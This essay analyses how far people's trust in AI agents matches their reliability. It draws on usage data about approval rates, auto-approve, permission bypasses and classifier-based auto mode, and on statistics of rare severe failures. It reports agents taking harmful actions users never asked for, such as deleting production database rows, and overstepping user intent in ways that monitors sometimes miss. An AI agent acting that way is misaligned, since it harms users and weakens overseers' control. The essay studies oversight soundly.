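# Trust in AI That Fits Average Reliability but Misses Rare, Severe Failures

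## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to match its reliability?

People who use AI systems have to decide how much of the work to check. Researchers have long studied this decision in cockpits and control rooms, and they usually advise that a person's trust in a system should match its reliability. They call such trust calibrated. But trust can match a system's average reliability, meaning the share of tasks it does correctly, and still not account for rare, severe failures.

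The decision to check less is usually undramatic. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much scrutiny. One had examined the output at first, then seen enough good results to think, "Okay, I can offload this. Let it do it." Another described asking a coding agent to build something, looking over a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Checking less was reasonable given the evidence these people had, but whether it was safe depends partly on failures they had not had a chance to see.

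### Agents, trust and reliance

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing a database or sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents as carrying out many steps without a person directing each one, whereas a simple chatbot gives an answer and stops. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have deleted files, published private data or made a payment before anyone checks its work. Checking is the effort people spend on finding errors in an AI's work before those errors do harm. Oversight is checking together with the ability to stop or reverse what the AI does.

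Trust is a person's expectation that the AI will do the task properly, and reliance is what the person does with that expectation, such as accepting output or granting permissions. This distinction owes much to Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect this process. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed put less thought into AI output when rushing to get the job done. So a person can rely heavily on an agent without trusting it much, and a drop in checking does not by itself prove that trust has gone up.

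### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. On their graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also define resolution as how finely trust separates levels of capability, so someone with poor resolution trusts a mediocre tool and an excellent one almost equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. A developer whose trust is specific might accept an agent's test files without reading them but still review every change to the payment code.

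In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of the automation.

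Experimenters studying AI advice have since turned these ideas into a score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments. In most of them, a person relies appropriately by accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting correct output is underreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance more broadly, to include handing over a task that the person should have kept. This definition suits agents better, since someone who delegates a whole job may never see a recommendation to accept or reject.

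### Where the cost goes missing

Applying any of these concepts usually means counting errors. The graph in Lee and See's review has one axis for capability and no separate axis for how severe a failure is. Lee and See do report that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour and depends on the timing and consequences of failures. But these findings describe how trust changes after someone notices a failure, not how much trust a system deserves when it has a severe fault that nobody has noticed.

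In principle, the concepts of misuse and disuse can account for how serious an error is. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) treats them as departures from rational behaviour, which is to rely on an aid when that maximises gains or minimises losses. But its measurements leave seriousness out. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from a computer's verdict. The instructions described missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there as equally serious. The study measured misuse as the error rate when the aid was wrong (27%) and disuse as the error rate when it was right (13%). That simplification is sensible in a laboratory, but on a battlefield the two mistakes would hardly be equally serious.

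Recent work mostly keeps the simplification. Raees and Papangelis record the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision, each as a 1 or a 0, but they don't record the stakes. They warn that the same metrics may not suit tasks with different stakes. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's predictions about skin lesions, and compared the participants' trust with the AI's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score (a blend of precision and recall). Precision and recall separate false alarms from missed melanomas, which accuracy does not, but neither measures how harmful a missed melanoma is.

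Ignoring how much harm each kind of error does can change which interface looks better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Because most of the advice was correct, the second interface scores higher for appropriate reliance, roughly 67% against 62%, although people using it caught fewer errors. But if accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the second interface does more harm overall. The two interfaces do equal harm at a ratio of about three and a half, which is low for an agent that can delete things.

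Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, are an exception. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the AI and the person disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own. They then measure performance in payoffs. $R$ is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two recommendations in every case. $R^m$ is the best payoff open to someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but on the right occasions. $B$ is what the real person achieves. $\Delta$ is how much better the ideal decision-maker does than someone who always follows the AI or always follows the human, whichever is better on average. Two kinds of loss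 follow:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

A person who defers to the AI the right share of the time, but in the wrong cases, can have no reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. Both losses are measured in payoffs, so a severe error counts for more than a minor one. However, the framework is only as good as the payoffs the experimenter chooses. If each right answer earns one point, every error counts the same.

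### How often, which cases, how much

The word "reliability" covers how often an agent errs, which cases it errs on, and how much harm its errors cause, so a user could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

Everyday use is most informative about how often an AI system fails, because each finished task adds an observation if the user can tell whether it went well. But users don't automatically learn from these observations. Participants in the skin-lesion study judged fifteen cases each, and their calibration did not steadily improve.

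Knowing which cases an AI system gets wrong is more useful than knowing how often it fails, because a user can then check only those cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Silent defects make the problem worse because they pass the visible tests and give the user no warning that a case needs closer checking.

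The harm a failure causes is the hardest of the three to learn from use. A severe failure does many times the harm of an ordinary error, often because nobody can undo it, and a single one can outweigh all of an agent's routine errors. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They report safety separately because averaging it with their other measures would hide these rare catastrophes. Their safety score is one minus the product of two numbers, the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. This improves on a success rate, but the gravest violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while real losses can differ by factors of thousands.

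### The argument that checking falls too low

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, give a recent version of the worry. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is independently warranted. Satisfactory use pushes reliance up, and severe failures may be too infrequent to push it back down. Theirs is a perspective piece, and the curve that illustrates the idea is a sketch, with no data behind it. In their account users end up relying too much. The argument can be put in a way that does not require anybody to be wrong about average performance:

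1. Experience sets the level of checking. People look closely at a new agent's work and ease off as good results accumulate.
2. Experience says little about rare failures. Someone who has given an agent 300 tasks has only about a 3% chance of having met a failure that strikes once in 10,000.
3. Attention falls as errors become rare. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.
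4. The person who skips a check often does not bear the whole loss. A developer saves ten minutes by not reading a change, and the customers whose records leak suffer most of the harm.
5. Many users can share one failure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that hospitals or infrastructure operators may buy the same AI system, so that a common weakness can disrupt many of them.
6. Checking can therefore fall below the level that people would jointly choose, even though nobody has misjudged how often the agent errs on average.

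This can happen even when no one is careless or badly informed. Experience and attention limit what one person can know and notice, but the problems of who bears the harm and of shared failures would remain even for a user who knew the risks perfectly. Lee and See also describe a loop that could keep the process going, in which people may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust may keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

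The argument holds only if three things are true of the failures. Ordinary errors must be a poor warning of severe ones, because if small errors reliably came before large ones, experience would be a good enough guide. The losses must be large enough to justify the extra checking. And a person who checks must have a fair chance of finding the problem.

### The case for checking less

The opposing view is that calibration requires users to check less as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose an agent used to get one task in ten wrong and now gets one in two hundred wrong, with errors no more harmful than before. A user who still read every line would be miscalibrated, because a check is worth making only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes. Lee and See report the psychologist Neville Moray's suggestion that imperfect monitoring of automation may be "eutactic",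 meaning that it strikes the best balance between the effort of watching and the probability of failure. If so, some missed failures result from a sensible policy rather than complacency. The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues fit this view quite well. People said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, and one would not directly use AI output for high-priority work.

Delegating too little to an AI system also leads to errors. In a second set of experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students could stake a small reward either on their own decisions or on those of an automated aid. Even among students who had learned that the aid performed far better than they did, 81% chose themselves. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, while the AI misled them in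 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not show that underreliance did twice the damage, but both kinds of error occurred. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

Both sides can accept that the loss a check prevents should outweigh the effort of checking. They disagree about whether the estimate of that loss should include failures the user has never seen and harm to other people. Someone on the opposing side can agree to include both and still deny that users should read more of what their agents produce. Backups make some failures reversible, and narrow permissions prevent an agent from causing others. Kasneci and Kasneci themselves recommend letting agents take low-risk actions automatically, asking a person to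 confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. A user could then stop reading routine work and still have protection where a mistake would be severe.

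## How closely do people supervise AI agents today?

Most public evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic can see usage records that outside researchers can't. It also has a commercial interest in people trusting its products, and in much of this research Claude labelled the records, because privacy rules keep Anthropic's staff from reading them. The records are fairly good evidence of how much work people hand over and how often they step in, but poor evidence of whether anybody would notice a severe failure.

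### Handing over whole tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types, two of automation and three of augmentation. The automation types are directive use, where a person hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, where the person reports results back so that Claude can correct its work. The augmentation types are developing a piece of work with Claude over several rounds, asking for explanations, and asking for comments on one's own work.

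Anthropic (2025) reported in *Tracking AI's role in the US and global economy* that the directive share on Claude.ai, its chat website, rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% that August. The company took this as a sign of users' growing trust. But Anthropic (2026) reported in *Economic primitives* that the share had fallen to 32% by November. The company suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have led people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Because the share was still higher than in January, Anthropic thought the trend toward automation was real but slower than it had appeared in August.

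The latest comparable data are from February 2026. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary of that edition's tables, lists automation at 44% of conversations and feedback loops at about 12%. Subtracting feedback loops from automation leaves roughly 32% for directive use, almost the same share as in November.

| Claude.ai conversations | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
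|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | about 32% (estimate) | 44% | 53% |

The users and tasks behind these percentages also changed. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that a growing number of sign-ups around February had brought in more casual users. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coding was also moving from the chat website to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts as part of its API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. Delegation is much more common on the API, where 77% of conversations were automation in August 2025. People could therefore have been delegating more of their work overall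 even though the directive share on Claude.ai stayed flat.

The API figures also have problems. Automation fell sharply in the February data, which PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows. Because Claude Code breaks a coding job into many small calls, it may be hard to tell from one call how much of the job the person delegated.

In June 2026 Anthropic changed its method again, replacing one-week samples with continuous sampling and combining ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, another of its agent products. It also compared how much Claude decided on its own in different products, using a five-point scale. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth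 in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when the products ran the same model, so the product seems to affect how much people delegate, whatever they think of the model.

None of this directly measures how much people check the AI's work. Someone may ask for a translation in one message and then go through it line by line, or spend ten rounds improving a spreadsheet without ever testing its formulas.

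### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring oversight. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users turned on auto-approve. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions over 40% did. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

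Anthropic's explanation is that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This explanation is plausible and counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But interruptions are only a weak sign of checking. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the person already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious harm, but the categories don't distinguish them from minor ones, such as correcting a variable name.

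The most experienced users on the curve are also unusual. Anthropic included only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start.

Anthropic examined individual tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified whether a person was involved in each call, based on the surrounding context. It detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because manual validation showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, a customer might review an agent's work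 later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Anthropic says the gap likely exists because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Either way, the pattern is a little worrying because human involvement may be lowest where Claude is most likely to fail. *Economic primitives* found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Claude Code partly offset this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that helps only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty.

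In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Claude judged 0.8% of actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about the typical action, but it doesn't measure how often agents fail severely, since most emails to customers do no harm even though they can't be unsent. An agent may also take many actions on one task. If irreversible actions were evenly spread, a task with 100 tool calls would include about one.

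Anthropic also grouped similar actions into clusters and scored each cluster for risk. To protect privacy, it excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so the risk analysis leaves out unusual uses of agents.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from the same study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that something besides better models was responsible. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

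METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. Anthropic cited this estimate alongside the longest turns, but acknowledged that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is based on how long the work would take a human, in tests with no real-world consequences, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

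Calling this an overhang is also problematic. Users who hold back may be underestimating the agent, or they may be allowing for how severe its failures can be, which a success rate doesn't measure.

Expert users, at least, seem to benefit more from letting agents work independently. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's led to about twelve. Novices in the subject reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above.

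Claude rated people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and by who corrected whom, so good checking helped someone count as an expert. The result therefore doesn't prove that experts delegate more because they know when it is safe. Verified success also required a visible sign, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's own confirmation, and a session that left a hidden defect could still count.

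Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating software can affect a live system immediately, so if this trend continues, the same level of checking will protect people less.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature launched in March 2026, gives the approval rate as 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives it as 97%. Anthropic did not describe the sample behind either number, so the difference may not reflect a real rise.

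A high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who approves 97% of requests rejects 30 out of 1,000, but the approval rate doesn't show whether the dangerous one is among them.

The number is more troubling because, according to the August article, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So people push back when they have something substantial to judge, and Anthropic concludes that many of them approve individual commands by reflex. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having spotted any danger. But the comparison suggests that people think more carefully about a few well-chosen decisions than about a stream of small ones.

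By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for permission. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97% figure excludes people who never see a prompt, so it probably overstates how much human review takes place.

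Comparable data from other companies are scarce. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. These figures reflect a classifier's decisions, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's human approval rate. But they suggest that Anthropic isn't the only company moving routine review from people to software.

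Anthropic's auto mode works similarly, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The case for this change is strong if users would otherwise approve commands reflexively. In Anthropic's own test, paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded in the engineering post that switching could be a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

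The change of default also makes it harder to apply the older statistics to current use. In auto mode, people approve few of the agent's actions, but software checks the riskier ones. Counting auto mode sessions together with sessions that bypass permissions would make oversight look weaker than it is.

### Earned trust, overreliance or different users

The figures have several possible explanations. People may be giving agents freedom that the agents' performance justifies, or they may be coming to rely on them too much. Or the averages may have changed because different people, with different work, entered the samples.

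A change in the mix of old and new users can't plausibly account on its own for the seven-point fall in directive conversations on Claude.ai between August and November 2025. In February 2026, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were directive in 29.4% of conversations, and newer users in 38.1%. With a gap of that size, the newer users' share of conversations would have had to drop by about 80 percentage points to produce the fall, which is not credible for a service that was growing quickly. A shift between subjects doesn't explain it well either, since Anthropic found that the move back toward augmentation was broad-based. New features are a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

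Who is in the sample matters more when Anthropic compares new users with long-standing ones, because people who had bad experiences may have left and early adopters may always have been more skilled. Anthropic acknowledges both problems in *Learning curves*. Long-standing users' conversations succeeded about three percentage points more often, even on the same narrowly defined tasks, but that comparison can't show that any particular person improved.

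The idea of earned trust has good support in coding. Experienced users grant more freedom, experts start longer chains of work, and at Anthropic success rose as interventions fell. On the chat website, however, more experienced users delegate less. Anthropic had suggested in 2025 that sophisticated users might automate more, but the February data went against this. Experienced users may adapt to the product, shaping a document closely in chat but letting a coding agent run because tests can check its work. If so, it is misleading to describe trust in AI as a single quantity that rises with use.

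Overreliance is the most convincing explanation for how people respond to permission prompts. They reject 3% of commands but 39% of plans, which is hard to explain if they read both carefully. Whether they overrely on agents more generally is uncertain, because the statistics rarely record whether the work they accepted was wrong. Part of the decline in reading is also unavoidable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which may be a better use of their time. People may also gradually lose the ability to check agents' work. Some staff told Anthropic that they worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code.

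### What would settle it

To know whether checks catch severe failures, we need to know how many severe failures agents were about to cause and how many of those a person or system stopped. The approval rate, the interruption rate and the directive share include neither number. The planted-command test provides both, but its testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

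The closest evidence from real use is an analysis in the August article. From May to June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is evidence that severe failures get past human approval, but it doesn't include the rate across all sessions or the number of harmful actions that people rejected. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

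A better study would follow the same people over time, on similar tasks, and record which model they used. If they used auto-approve more as their agents became more reliable, and the harm from accepted mistakes stayed low, that would suggest their trust was earned. If their use rose at the same rate whether or not the agent had improved, and the harm from accepted mistakes grew, that would suggest overreliance. If the averages changed but individuals hardly did, the explanation would be a change in who was using the agents. Companies would also need to grade mistakes by severity and keep looking for them after a session ends, since a defect nobody noticed may take months to appear.

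Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans first, and kept it optional for enterprise customers while their administrators reviewed it. Comparing severe incidents in each group before and after its own switch would give a rough estimate of how much protection human approval had provided, as long as Anthropic looked equally hard for incidents in both groups.

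## Why can a correct average error rate hide most of the risk?

After a year of steady use, most people know roughly how often their agent makes mistakes. If every mistake did about the same amount of harm, that rate would be enough to decide how much of the agent's work to check. But when a few mistakes do thousands of times more harm than the rest, nearly all of the risk can come from failures that barely change the error rate and that most users have never seen.

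### Expected loss and the price of a check

Expected loss is the average cost of failures per task. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results:

$$\text{expected loss} = p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots$$

Here *p* is the chance that a task suffers a given kind of failure, and *L* is how much harm that failure causes. An error rate is the sum of *p* over all kinds of failure, so it doesn't account for *L*.

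Checking costs something too, mostly time. Suppose a check costs *k* and catches a share *d* of each kind of failure before it does harm. The check pays when the loss it prevents is greater than its price:

$$d_1p_1L_1 + d_2p_2L_2 + \dots > k$$

It can make sense to check an agent that almost never errs if its rare errors are ruinous, while an agent that makes frequent but trivial errors may not need checking.

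The formula treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to losing $10 for certain. That is reasonable for a large company, which can absorb an occasional big loss. But if the loss would bankrupt a freelancer, they should be willing to pay more than $10 to avoid the risk.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A user gives an agent 2,500 tasks a year, and the user bears the whole cost of any failure.

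| | Chance per task | Cost | Expected loss per task | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 2% | $20 | $0.40 | 50 |
| Severe failure | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10.00 | 0.25 |

Severe failures account for $10 of the $10.40 expected loss per task, or 96%, although only about one failure in 200 is severe. The user sees around 50 ordinary errors a year, enough to get a good sense of how common they are. But about 78% of users see no severe failure in a year, since the chance of getting through 2,500 tasks without one is 0.9999 to the power of 2,500. If these users put the agent's error rate at 2%, their trust is calibrated to its average reliability, because the true rate is 2.01%.

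Suppose a $3 check catches 80% of both kinds of failure. It prevents $8.32 of expected loss per task, so it is worth making. But someone who has seen only ordinary errors would value it at 80% of $0.40, or $0.32, and will probably stop checking.

In most years, dropping the check will look like a good decision. A user who drops it saves $7,500 a year and loses about $800 to ordinary errors that it would have caught. The 78% of users who have no severe failure end the year about $6,700 better off, while the other 22% lose at least $100,000 each.

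This result depends on the check finding severe failures. If it catches 80% of ordinary errors, it must also catch about 27% of severe ones to be worth $3. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's paid testers caught, the check would save only $1.68. The user would be right to drop it, but would do better to replace it with one that catches more severe failures.

Whether the $3 check is worth its cost also depends on how often severe failures occur. With everything else unchanged, the check is worthwhile if they occur more than about once in 30,000 tasks. The user therefore needs to know whether the true rate is above that level, which would take a very long time to learn from experience.

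### What a clean record can rule out

Call a record clean if it contains no severe failures, whatever ordinary errors it contains. If severe failures occur independently with probability *p* per task, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record is even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

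After 2,500 clean tasks, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 3 in 2,500, or about 1 in 833. At that rate, severe failures would cost $120 per task. A clean year is compatible with an agent that never fails severely or one twelve times as dangerous as the agent in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, or twelve years. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 30,000, where the $3 check stops saving money, would take 36 years.

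In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show this with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

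That is the best case, since it assumes no one dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. In the running example, 96 severe failures would take 960,000 tasks and cost $9.6 million. Agents' safety becomes harder to measure as they improve, just as Kalra and Paddock point out for cars.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that the last failures are hard to find because testers tend to find and fix the most frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In one set of test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third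 of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Developers can't remove faults from a language model one by one like this, but if they work from users' complaints, they will also hear about the frequent failures first.

With faster computers, a developer doesn't have to wait twelve years to run an agent on 30,000 simulated tasks. But more testing shifts the doubt to the test itself, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back on their earlier paper. The simulated tasks have to resemble what users will really ask for, and whoever grades the results has to be able to recognise a silent defect.

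### What the user believed beforehand

The 95% bound doesn't give the probability that an agent is dangerous. For that, one also has to judge how likely it was to be dangerous before anyone used it. Bayesian statistics combines this earlier belief, called the prior, with the record. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, the expected rate of severe failure after *n* tasks with *x* severe failures is

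$$\frac{a+x}{b+n}$$

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the prior. Roughly speaking, the user starts out as if they had already seen *a* severe failures in *b* tasks. Here is what three users of the agent in the example should conclude after 2,500 clean tasks, with *a* set to 1 for all of them:

| Prior | Expected severe-failure rate after the clean year | Severe loss per task | Value of the $3 check |
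|---|---|---|---|
| No information (*b* = 0) | 1 in 2,500 | $40.00 | $32.32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | $8.00 | $6.72 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 102,500 | $0.98 | $1.10 |

The user who began with an estimate of 1 in 10,000 should keep checking, and the user who began with 1 in 100,000 should stop. Their year of experience contributes little to this difference, since it lowers the expected severe loss from $10 to $8 for the first user and by two cents for the second. Even if the second user had a severe failure that year, the check would be worth only $1.88 by this calculation.

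A user with no prior information about a system should be quite worried. Littlewood and Strigini show that after any period without a severe failure, such a user should expect only a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length. After one year without a severe failure, the chance of one in the next year is therefore 50%. They conclude that a feasible amount of testing can assure someone of very high reliability only if they were nearly convinced of it at the start.

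Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, measured how much the prior matters for self-driving cars. In their method, an assessor states only how confident they are that the car meets its design goal, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. In their example, the goal was to be 100 times safer than a human driver. With 90% confidence in advance that the car met this goal, 69 million miles without a death were enough to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With only 10% confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million.

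A strong prior can replace hundreds of millions of miles of safe driving, but only if there are good reasons for it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) concludes that, for self-driving cars and civil aviation, substantial confidence has to come partly from sources other than safe operation. For an AI agent, a good reason might be that its permissions don't allow it to delete the customer database, which is a much stronger reason than a year of well-written emails.

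An old version's record is weaker evidence about a new version. Suppose the first version of a car has driven Zhao and colleagues' 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no more dangerous, the second version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, the second version needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first version's 69 million because the assessor's strong prior applied only to the first version.

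A history of successful updates doesn't solve this problem either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Someone who started with no view on how good the method was should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe updates in a row, the chance that the sixth is unsafe is therefore one in seven. An assessor may be justified in being more confident, but only for reasons beyond those five successes.

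### How risk builds up over long tasks

So far every task has carried the same risk, but people give agents longer jobs as the agents improve. If each step has a small chance *s* of causing a severe failure, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one over *m* steps is

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

Suppose the tasks in the running example take 20 steps each, which makes the risk 1 in 200,000 per step. If the user then hands over jobs of 1,000 steps, the risk rises to about 1 in 200 per job and the expected severe loss to about $500 per job. The user may remember 2,500 tasks without a disaster, but those tasks total only 50,000 steps, as many as 50 of the new jobs.

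Doing the same work in fewer, longer jobs doesn't add to the yearly risk, because the number of steps stays the same. But each job then justifies a much more thorough check. A check at the end is also less useful, since the agent may have done the damage hundreds of steps earlier.

The steps in a real run aren't independent, because agents build on their own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect typically became visible after about another two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

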